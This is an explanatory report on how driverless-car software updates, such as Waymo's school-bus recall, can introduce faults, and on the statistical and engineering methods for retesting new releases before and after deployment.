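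These five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than they seem, because some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old release. The 19 violations occurred from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish updating its fleet until 17 November. The district had no way to tell which release the cars were running, and Waymo's letter had given it reason to think the matter was closed.

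The dates also cast doubt on Waymo's explanation. FOX 7 Austin reported violations from the first week of classes in August, weeks before most of the fleet had the software release that Waymo blames. Waymo's filing attributes only 12 citations to the fault, the earliest on 25 September. Koopman adds in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the cars never visibly slowed or stopped, whereas the recall describes cars that yielded and then moved off. More than one fault probably caused the violations.

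Violations from December onwards are stronger evidence against the repair. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, where two Waymo cars went through four hours of tests, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January brought the total to 24. Waymo filed its December recall for the update it had already installed in November, so the recall brought no new software, though Koopman counts it as another failed fix.

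The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November and about 0.6 a week over the next two months. School holidays account for part of the drop. The update probably helped, but violations continued after it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act, has examined the 12 January case. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the software from a distance, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

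This failure differed from the one in the recall. The software stopped correctly and went wrong only after a human gave it false information, so it could have passed a test that covered the software alone. Retests of driverless taxis would need to include the remote staff and the questions they receive. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it later added a violation on 25 March to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

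In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This does not show that the update made matters worse, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while the period afterwards was longer and more people were watching for violations. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing and press reports. However, citations depend on someone recording the violation,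 and schools were closed for part of that time.

Waymo and its critics also disagree about how human drivers compare. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that none of the incidents under investigation in January had involved a collision, and that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's safety around school buses was superior to that of human drivers. Koopman divides the 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin and gets 12%, compared with roughly 1% for the area's human drivers. His comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi that works all day meets more buses than a car that is parked most of the day. The right measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Koopman also cites the district's finding that about 98% of drivers who received one citation did not receive a second. Waymo received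 many, though it is in effect one driver operating 200 cars.

Waymo also needed more than one attempt to deal with motorway roadworks. On six occasions in April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a slip road and into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to track and respond to closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and updated the software in the second half of June. The April measures seem to have dealt with closures that Waymo could learn of in advance but left the cars poor at recognising roadworks themselves.

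### Older faults, and updates that made cars safer

Some recalls concern weaknesses that no particular update introduced. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. The recall covers every version of the company's fifth-generation software before a November 2024 release that "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. Waymo filed the report in May 2025, more than four months after the whole fleet had the better software. This recall is evidence in favor of updates, since a series of them reduced the danger.

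In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo narrowed the operating conditions the same day, using weather controls and map changes, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It filed the recall in May, while still developing a permanent remedy. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, perhaps because the weakness was there from the start or because nobody traced it to a particular release.

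Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recalled the software in 270 vehicles in May 2025 after one of its empty taxis wrongly predicted another car's movement and collided with it in Las Vegas. That December it recalled 332 vehicles that could cross the centre line near junctions. Zoox fixed both faults with updates.

The clearest improvement was the 2018 Tesla braking update that Abuelsamid criticised. Consumer Reports had measured the Model 3's stopping distance from 60 mph at 152 feet and declined to recommend the car. Tesla adjusted its anti-lock braking software over the air, and within about ten days the magazine measured 133 feet, a reduction of 19 feet, which is more than the length of the car. The update had no official retest, but it improved the one measure the public could see. A rule that held it back for months would have left drivers with the longer stopping distance.

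### Waymo's crash record over many releases

Waymo answers criticism of particular faults by pointing to its overall crash record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same kinds of road. The researchers calculated Waymo's rates from the crash reports that NHTSA requires and the miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% lower, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. By January 2026, Waymo was claiming that its cars had driven more than 100 million miles and had 12 times fewer crashes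 that injured pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%.

Waymo's employees wrote the study and the company supplied the mileage, though outsiders can check the crash reports. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so comparisons of minor crashes are less reliable than those of serious ones. The bigger problem for judging updates is that the study combines miles driven on many versions of the software. Its data end in January 2025, seven months before the release that Waymo blames for the school-bus fault, so none of its 56.7 million miles were driven on that release.

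Koopman raises this objection about Waymo's whole record of more than 100 million miles. In his follow-up, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he writes that the school-bus failures were either new, in which case the earlier miles had not predicted them, or old, in which case Waymo had missed them or left them uncorrected.

The arithmetic of averages supports his objection. If release i drives mᵢ miles and crashes at a rate of rᵢ per mile, the overall rate is

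R = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

In a hypothetical example, 50 releases drive two million miles each, and human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles. Forty-nine of the releases have one per million, and one bad release has six, which is worse than the human drivers. The total is 110 crashes in 100 million miles, or 1.1 per million, so the company can truthfully report 78% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without the bad release the figure would have been 80%, a difference few people would notice. A fault that causes traffic violations but no collisions, like the one involving school buses, does not change the average crash rate.

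The average is still useful evidence about updates in general. If ten of the 50 releases had been as bad as that one, the reduction would have shrunk to 60%. If a company's cars keep crashing much less than human drivers across many releases, few of its updates can be causing many more crashes. Publishing miles and crashes for each release would let outsiders look for the exceptions.

### Why recall counts cannot give the share of harmful updates

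Dividing the number of recalls by the number of updates does not give the chance that an update does harm, because recalls do not correspond to harmful updates. The gates-and-chains recall covers more than two years of software but counts once. In its filings on floods and roadworks, Waymo does not attribute the problems to any update.

Some harmful updates never lead to a recall. A company may correct a fault in its next release without calling it a safety defect. NHTSA says manufacturers must file a recall notice whenever an over-the-air update removes an unreasonable safety risk, but InsideEVs noted in 2021 that Tesla had released an earlier update without filing a notice. Other faults go unnoticed because nobody is able to observe them. Austin found its violations on bus cameras, which many towns don't have.

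The number of vehicles recalled is also a poor measure of harm. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles in the school-bus recall had the defect, because they all ran the same software. The figure reflects the size of the fleet, and a trivial fault in the same release would have produced the same number.

The total number of updates is also missing, because recall filings leave out updates that caused no trouble. Three of the cases here began with a harmful update. That would be 10% of 30 releases or 1% of 300, not counting any harmful updates that nobody detected. Releases also differ too much for one percentage to describe them all.

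The filings show more clearly how long a harmful update stays on the road before someone notices, which matters just as much in deciding whether a retest is worth the delay. Tesla owners noticed the false braking within hours. Waymo's monitoring detected the first school-bus case about a week after the faulty release reached most of the fleet, but its engineers didn't identify the cause until October, and the last cars received the correction in mid-November. A test before release could have prevented roughly two months of violations, provided it included a stopped school bus and kept the car waiting long enough for the software to decide that the bus was in the way.

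## How many miles of testing would each new version need?

A scenario test catches only the faults that its designers thought to test for. A company could find other faults by driving each new release in ordinary traffic and counting what goes wrong, but serious crashes are so rare that the cars would have to drive an enormous distance before the count was informative.

### Miles without a death

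Suppose a release causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To have confidence C that the true rate is below r, a tester must drive so far that a release with rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

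e^(−rn) = 1 − C, which gives n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. The figure comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They made the same calculation for injuries and crashes, and worked out how long 100 test cars would take if they drove day and night at an average of 25 mph:

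| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 test cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

In this calculation, 95% confidence means that a release at least as deadly as human drivers would have no more than a 5% chance of completing the miles without a death. It does not mean a 95% chance that the release is safe. Even a release with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time. If one death occurs, the tester needs about 435 million miles for the same confidence.

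A stricter target raises the mileage further. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets the limit at 0.71 events per 100 million miles and doubles the resulting mileage as a safety margin, for a total of 844 million miles.

Assuming that miles are independent can also make a release look safer than it is. A taxi that passes the same junction every day, for example, is largely repeating one test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, over a large number of tests, assuming independence can lead to the most optimistic conclusion that an assessor's prior beliefs allow.

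### Starting the count again with every release

The 275 million miles apply to software that doesn't change during those miles. Waymo's fleet now adds 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, the fleet would have to drive one release for 16 and a half months without a death.

Suppose the company replaced its software every six weeks and had to restart testing from zero with each release. It would go through about a dozen releases in the time needed to test one. Each release would drive 23 million miles before being replaced. If nobody died in those miles, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below 13 per 100 million miles, which is twelve times the human rate.

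Combining the miles from different releases doesn't help much either. Waymo's cars had only recently passed 200 million driverless miles in total when the company published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* in August 2026. Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis reached 10 million miles in December, though it was unclear whether that total included supervised driving.

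A larger fleet can finish the testing sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 vehicles could drive the necessary miles in six weeks. But a company that tests a release with 10,000 vehicles on the road has already deployed it, so its passengers and everyone around them bear the risk.

### Comparing two releases

A regulator may care more about whether release B is worse than release A than about whether it is safer than human drivers. To compare the releases, the company drives each one for n miles and counts an event such as injury crashes. Let a and b be the true rates per mile. The variance of such random counts equals their average, so the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of √((a + b)/n).

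A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when release B's measured rate exceeds release A's by more than 1.645 standard deviations. If the releases are equally safe, this gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the test's power), the true difference must be another 0.842 standard deviations larger. Setting b − a equal to 2.487 standard deviations and solving for n gives:

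n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (a + b) / (b − a)²

For a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 events per million miles, this is 6.19 × 2.2 / 0.04, or about 340 million miles on each release. The company would expect about 340 events with release A and 408 with release B. Larger rises are much easier to detect:

| Rate under release B (release A: 1.0 per million miles) | Miles on each release | Time if both share a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter |
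|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 billion | 13 years |
| 1.2 | 340 million | 3.4 years |
| 1.5 | 62 million | 32 weeks |
| 2.0 | 19 million | 10 weeks |

Data from only six weeks of fleet driving would be enough to reliably detect a rise to about 2.3 events per million miles, but probably not a smaller one. A retrained network could therefore cause 50% more crashes and be out of service before the increase was detected.

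Part of the mileage is needed to measure release A. If the company already knew release A's rate exactly, release B would need about 186 million miles instead of 340 million. Old records are an imperfect substitute because the fleet may have collected them in another season or city. Running both releases on the same streets at the same time removes that difference, but requires keeping the old software in half the cars.

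Kalra and Paddock compared automated vehicles with human drivers, and made the easier assumption that the human rate is known exactly. Even so, they found that it would take more than 11 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one with 80% power. They note that the human rate is uncertain and changes over time, which would add to the mileage. Comparing two releases at least avoids the under-reporting of human crashes.

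Failing to find a significant difference between two releases does not show that they are equally safe. A company that drove each for a thousand miles would almost never find one, so a rule that banned only releases shown to be worse would reward companies for testing too little. Kalra and Paddock mention the remedy, a non-inferiority test, which the new system passes only if the data rule out its being worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. If the margin is 20% and the two releases are in fact equally safe, this test requires about 309 million miles on each.

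Companies will also want to look at the figures before the test ends. If they check every week and stop at the first favourable result, they will pass bad releases too often. Sequential tests are designed to account for repeated checks, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) draws on them as it explores ways to reduce the mileage.

### Counting milder events

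The comparison needs roughly 750 events in total to detect a 20% rise, whatever the event is, so more common events require fewer miles. If cars brake hard 100 times per million miles, a 20% rise becomes detectable after 3.4 million miles on each release. A fleet of Waymo's size could drive that distance on both releases in under two weeks. For an event that happens once every thousand miles, each release needs 340,000 miles, which a hundred test cars could drive in six days.

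This works only if the mild event is related to injuries in the same way in both releases, and an update can change that relation. For example, a better pedestrian detector may make the car brake hard more often and hit fewer people, while a worse one may reduce hard braking because it misses pedestrians the car should have braked for.

Safety researchers distinguish lagging indicators, which are measured accidents, from leading indicators, which are near misses and similar warning signs. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, say the main difficulty is establishing how leading indicators relate to accidents. One popular indicator is the disengagement, when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider the trend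 in disengagements useful for planning but reject it as a basis for safety decisions.

The records may lack the necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not which type of failure occurred, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to interpret the data cautiously.

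Needless interventions are also hard to identify. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends on how the simulation models other road users. Every near miss in the count could involve such a judgement, whereas a collision leaves physical evidence.

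### Carrying evidence over from the old release

The mileage formula uses no information about a release except how far it has driven. One of the researchers behind an alternative method objects to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list of safety engineers. The researcher points out that nobody would build an automated vehicle without extensive precautions, so a more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the developer's existing confidence.

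An assessor can answer that question with Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and update it as the cars drive. When almost no deaths occur, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements that they can defend. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit the statements.

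Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than a very low target ε, and wants confidence C that it is no higher than an acceptable limit r. In the least favourable prior, all the remaining doubt sits just above r, where it is hardest to dispel. The number of miles needed without a death is:

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (r − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set r at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet the target needs 69 million miles of testing to reach 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, compared with 275 million under the simple formula.

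In the first case, most of the assurance comes from the prior belief, so the saving is less impressive than it seems. Someone who is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is no more dangerous than they are. The 69 million miles raise that confidence by five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues would base the prior belief partly on a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They admit that retraining the main driving software changes which failures the monitor has to catch. An update can therefore weaken the prior belief even if the monitor is unchanged.

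Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new release. Suppose release A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has confidence φ that release B is no worse. The miles that release B then needs depend very strongly on φ. The 95% row below applies their formula to a value they did not report:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A (φ) | Death-free miles needed on release B |
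|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

An assessor who is 95% sure that the update did no harm must ask for slightly more driving than release A needed from scratch. This counterintuitive result arises because the two assessments start from different beliefs. The assessor was 90% confident that release A met a very demanding target, but claims only that release B is probably no worse than release A. Zhao and colleagues accept that calculating the result both with and without the old evidence can be informative.

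Further safe driving by release A can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence in release B. As release A's record grows, the assessor becomes sure that release A is extremely safe. Under the least favourable prior, the cases in which release A is extremely safe include those in which release B is worse, and these cases eventually outweigh the others.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with the stronger assumption that, however safe release A really is, release B is no worse with probability φ. More miles on release A then always help, but before release B has driven its first mile, the confidence that the method guarantees can approach φ and never exceed it. If a regulator requires 95% confidence and the company can justify a φ of only 90%, no number of miles on release A alone will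 be enough.

The argument then depends on how the company justifies φ. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives examples of changes that can support a high value. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the car safely, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Removing a known bug gives weaker support, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. A retrained pedestrian detector that misses 80 people its predecessor found gives even weaker support, because some of its failures are new.

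Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar changes have reduced safety in the past. If a company relied on that record alone, the mileage formula implies that it would need about 300 harmless updates in a row to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its updates do harm. At one update every six weeks, that would take about 35 years. Someone would also have to establish that each of the 300 was harmless, which is the same problem the company faces with the new update.

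Some engineering standards avoid the difficulty by not letting evidence carry over to a new version. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues have some sympathy with the objection that this is too strict, because a small change seldom makes a system radically less reliable. The old record remains relevant, but it is hard to determine how much weight to give it.

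In the newest work, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give an example in which the season changes from winter to summer and the software stays the same. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer scenarios. They leave software updates to future work.

### Making dangerous moments more frequent

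Testers can also reduce the miles needed by exposing the car to more danger than it would meet in ordinary traffic, as Liu and colleagues do in their simulated crash-rate test. Weighting the results to correct for the extra danger keeps the estimate unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many runs.

In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others published a particularly fast method of this kind, dense deep reinforcement learning, in Nature. Software agents control the surrounding cars and learn by trial and error when a dangerous manoeuvre will be most revealing. Normally they would learn very slowly, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. They then tested a real car running Autoware on motorway and urban test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic overlaid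 on the real road. The evaluation was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

A speed-up on that scale would reduce 275 million miles to somewhere between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. A hundred test cars could drive this distance in an hour to five days, and a simulator could cover it without any cars. A simulator can also start two releases from exactly the same traffic situations, which makes them easier to compare. Most encounters will end the same way for both, so testers need to examine only the ones that differ.

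The result is only as realistic as the simulated traffic. According to *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, an article by the US National Science Foundation, the researchers focused on moving objects and road geometry, though others could extend the approach to weather. An update that made the car drive worse in heavy rain would not have changed the score. If the traffic model contains no wheelchair users, no weighting can show how the car responds to them.

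Another weakness is that the method could miss faults introduced by an update. Liu and colleagues choose which manoeuvres to make more common by multiplying how often each occurs in real traffic by how likely it is to cause a crash. They estimate the likelihood of a crash with a model of human driving, which stands in for the automated car. But a retrained network may fail in a situation that a human driver would handle easily, such as when the car ahead slows down gently. The simulator would then not concentrate tests on that situation. The estimated crash rate would still be right on average over infinitely many runs, but any single run could easily miss the fault and give a rate that is too low.

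Other drivers' reactions matter as well. People usually brake or swerve when they see a crash coming, and *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations for often leaving this out, which makes their collisions unrealistically aggressive. Its alternative, CrashSim, finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. Some errors of this kind will cancel out when a company compares two releases in the same simulator, unless the update changes how much the car relies on others to get out of the way.

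Many simulated tests are not designed to estimate a real crash rate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software. The ranking adds up failures in ordinary and critical situations, with no stated relation between the mix of tests and what happens on real roads, and it counts many failures that were not the tested car's fault. A release could rise in such a ranking while becoming more dangerous in the situations its passengers meet most often. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for firmer statistical rules on when to stop testing, how to estimate the remaining risk, and how to support claims that a simulator is realistic.

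### Claims that a test can settle before release

The mileage formula gives much smaller numbers when it is applied to encounters instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a release stops for at least 99% of stopped school buses, a tester needs 299 encounters without a failure. For 99.9%, the tester needs 2,995. A company could stage 299 encounters on a track and the rest of the 2,995 in simulation before any passenger rode with the new software. The encounters would have to differ in light, position and waiting time, because 299 copies of the same situation amount to little more than one test. The result would apply only to the mix of encounters tested, so the tests could reveal a known kind of fault but not one nobody had thought of.

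A test fleet can also rule out a severe decline in overall safety. A hundred cars driving day and night for six weeks would cover about 2.5 million miles. If they had no crashes, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the release's crash rate was below 119 per 100 million miles, compared with the 190 that American drivers report. But with trained drivers at the wheel, the company would also have to judge which of their interventions had prevented a crash.

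Developers cannot feasibly drive enough ordinary miles before release to show that a new version causes fewer deaths than human drivers, or that its injury crashes have not risen by a fifth. Accelerated simulation can estimate both, but its results apply only to the simulated world, and checking how well the simulation matches real roads requires driving on them.

Bishop and colleagues propose a more modest claim, about the chance of an accident during a limited period. Suppose the company first installs release B in 20 taxis that each drive 1,000 miles a week. Even if the release were ten times as deadly as human drivers, the chance of a death in that week would be about 0.2%. If all 500 taxis had the release, the chance would be about 5%. A small first stage therefore limits the harm but doesn't prove that the release is safe. In their method, each period without an accident increases the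 distance the fleet can drive before the risk exceeds an agreed limit, and a growing fleet covers that distance sooner.

Other industries have faced the same statistical problem. Western aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but Bishop and colleagues note that these regulators do not require statistical proof of this for software. They accept evidence that the developer followed good practice. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider this approach more realistic, but these nuclear systems usually have less extreme targets because each is only one of several layers of protection.

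## How can engineers find out what an update has changed?

Test mileage cannot show before release whether a new version is as safe as the old one, so engineers look for differences between the two. They put each new version through a release pipeline, a series of checks that starts at a desk and ends with passengers on board. No single metric or method is enough to evaluate safety, according to Waymo's *safe to deploy* (2025), which describes twelve criteria that guide the company's deployment decisions.

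### Checks before the software drives

Engineers start with change-impact analysis, which lists everything the change could affect. They trace which functions use the altered code, which data pass between them, and which safety requirements depend on the result. They use the list to decide which tests to rerun and which documents to reopen. The analysis can miss connections that nobody knows about. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from such a connection between new predictions and an older feature.

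Unit tests run single functions on prepared inputs and compare the outputs with known answers. They take seconds and catch simple mistakes, such as returning a distance in feet when the next function needs metres. They cannot catch faults that appear only when several correct functions run together.

Scenario regression tests cover whole driving situations, many of them taken from past failures. Repeating one past failure exactly is a weak test, because a new release may avoid it through a chance difference in timing. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes how to extract a failure's root cause and generate variations around it. After an update, engineers rerun these variations to see whether the cause persists, weakens or disappears. For the school-bus fault, they might vary the length of the wait, the light and the position of the bus.

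Such a library contains only known kinds of failure. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* points out that sensor recordings and simulation logs can change with the software, so the tests may also differ between releases. If engineers correct 50 scenarios, they need to rerun release A on the corrected versions before comparing it with release B.

Engineers can use differential testing to look for changes nobody expected. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a program that searches for scenarios in which the updated system performs better or worse than the original. The program can do this without being given the ideal speed for each scenario. It can apply a rule, for example that a car approaching a pedestrian should slow down when visibility falls, and measure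 how differently the two releases break it. A fault that both releases share will not show up as a difference.

The next check is to replay sensor recordings from real drives through the new release. This works well for a pedestrian detector, because the detector's earlier reports do not affect what the camera recorded. It works badly for a planner, because the recording cannot change in response to the planner's decisions. If release B would have braked sooner, for example, the recording still shows the view from a car that kept going.

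Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, measured how misleading it can be to test driving software without letting it drive. They took two research planners, which choose a path from the positions of surrounding objects, and retrained each in seven steps on groups of real driving logs. They then scored the planners in open-loop and closed-loop tests. The open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 20 seconds, so each decision affects the situation it faces next.

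The final version of one planner, PlanTF, had a smaller open-loop error than the original in 6 of 12 training runs, but all 12 final versions scored worse in closed loop. A company that relied on open-loop error would have approved six planners that drove worse, although the 64-scenario driving test was too small to confirm every decline. Open-loop error did reveal the four runs in which the other planner collapsed completely. Li, Mao and colleagues recommend using open-loop error to detect collapses and closed-loop results to judge the other updates.

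### Checks in which the software drives

Closed-loop simulation can cover thousands of dangerous situations overnight without endangering anyone, but it misses whatever the simulator leaves out. Hardware tests then run the release on the car's own type of computer, with artificial sensor signals sent through the real connections. They can reveal late results, memory that fills up, or chips that lose contact with each other. Tesla's false-braking fault of 2021 appeared only after a car woke from a mode in which one chip sleeps, so a test rig that stayed on all day would have missed it.

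On a closed track, engineers can test the release in a real car, with its actual brakes and tyres. They can stage only a limited number of encounters there, and a dummy on rails does not hesitate or change course as a pedestrian might.

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new release runs in a car on public roads without controlling it. Release A drives, while release B receives the same live sensor data but only logs the manoeuvres it plans. Engineers study the moments when the two releases' plans differ. This could have revealed the school-bus fault, because the log would have shown release B planning to drive on while release A waited.

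Slow errors are harder to see in silent running. If release B tends to drift towards the kerb, release A keeps steering the car back to the middle of the lane, so release B begins every plan from a good position. Other drivers also react to release A's driving. Silent running therefore has the same weakness as replay, though it covers current streets and weather.

Finally, a staged release lets the new version drive among the public. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* describes a staged release of a new vehicle, in which Waymo's employees rode first, in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the company planned to admit the public later in the year. The first stage has to include the conditions that engineers need to test. If twenty taxis receive a release during the school holidays, for example, they will meet few school buses with their lights flashing.

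If the first stage goes badly, the company can roll back the update by reinstalling release A. This works only if release A is still compatible with the car's current maps, sensors and stored data, so engineers need to test the rollback too. Rolling back also restores any fault that release B had fixed.

### How far to trust the simulator

Engineers show that a simulator is credible by comparing its results with measurements from real vehicles. They brake a car on a wet track and check whether the simulated car stops in the same distance. They rebuild a photographed scene in the simulator and check whether the detector makes the same mistakes on the simulated image as on the photograph. They also repeat whole track tests in simulation, as Waymo has done with some of its collision tests.

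These comparisons show the simulator's margin of error. Suppose simulated cars stop up to 50 centimetres from where real ones do, and the error varies from one test to the next. A simulated improvement of 20 centimetres in a single test would not show that the new release brakes better. For updates, it matters most that simulated and track tests favour the same release, so engineers should run both releases on the track in a sample of scenarios. Matching results in dry daylight would still be little evidence that the simulator is reliable in snow.

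Engineers also need to check how the simulated traffic behaves, because it can change how harmful an update appears. Li, Mao and colleagues tested their planners both with vehicles that repeated recorded movements and with vehicles that reacted to the car. On a scale from 0 to 1, one updated version of PlanTF scored 0.150 lower than the original in the recorded traffic, but only 0.057 lower in the reactive traffic.

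Simulations of rare events are the hardest to check. Waymo has a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google model that generates artificial worlds. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026), the company says it can generate camera and laser data for a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Waymo probably has no test-track measurements of elephants to compare with the generated data, so its engineers can verify only parts of such a scene. A retrained detector might also react to faint flaws in generated images that the old detector ignored. Engineers therefore need to repeat part of the credibility check after the detector changes, even if the simulator stays the same.

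International rules on this are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 paper in which the European Commission reviews the requirements for virtual, track and real-world tests in the second phase of the UN rules. Items that need more work include how to test whether a safety case is suitable.

### Why engineers cannot retest only the part they retrained

Retraining a neural network on one kind of input can also change how it handles others, because the same weights contribute to many outputs. For example, training on people with walking frames can change how the network responds to cyclists.

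Retraining only a small part of a planner can still make it fail tests it used to pass. Li, Mao and colleagues froze all the original weights of their second planner and trained only small added layers, equal to 0.61% of its size. Its closed-loop score stayed close to 0.8 on average through the first six retraining steps, then fell to 0.318 after the seventh, which used a group of recordings labelled "stationary". The original planner had passed 48 of 56 test scenarios. The updated version failed 28 of those and passed only two of the eight that the original had failed. Most of the damage affected situations outside the "stationary" group.

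Mixing stored examples from earlier groups into the training prevented this collapse, except when the harmful group came first and there were no earlier examples to mix in. The researchers left out the common technique of averaging the weights during training, which may have made the collapse more likely. A commercial developer might avoid this failure, but would have to test the other situations to find out.

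Comparing each candidate with the previous one can also hide a decline. In one run, PlanTF's last retraining step raised its score by 0.179 to 0.378, still below the original's 0.528. Engineers who looked only at that step would have recorded a success, so they need to compare the candidate with the release now in the cars.

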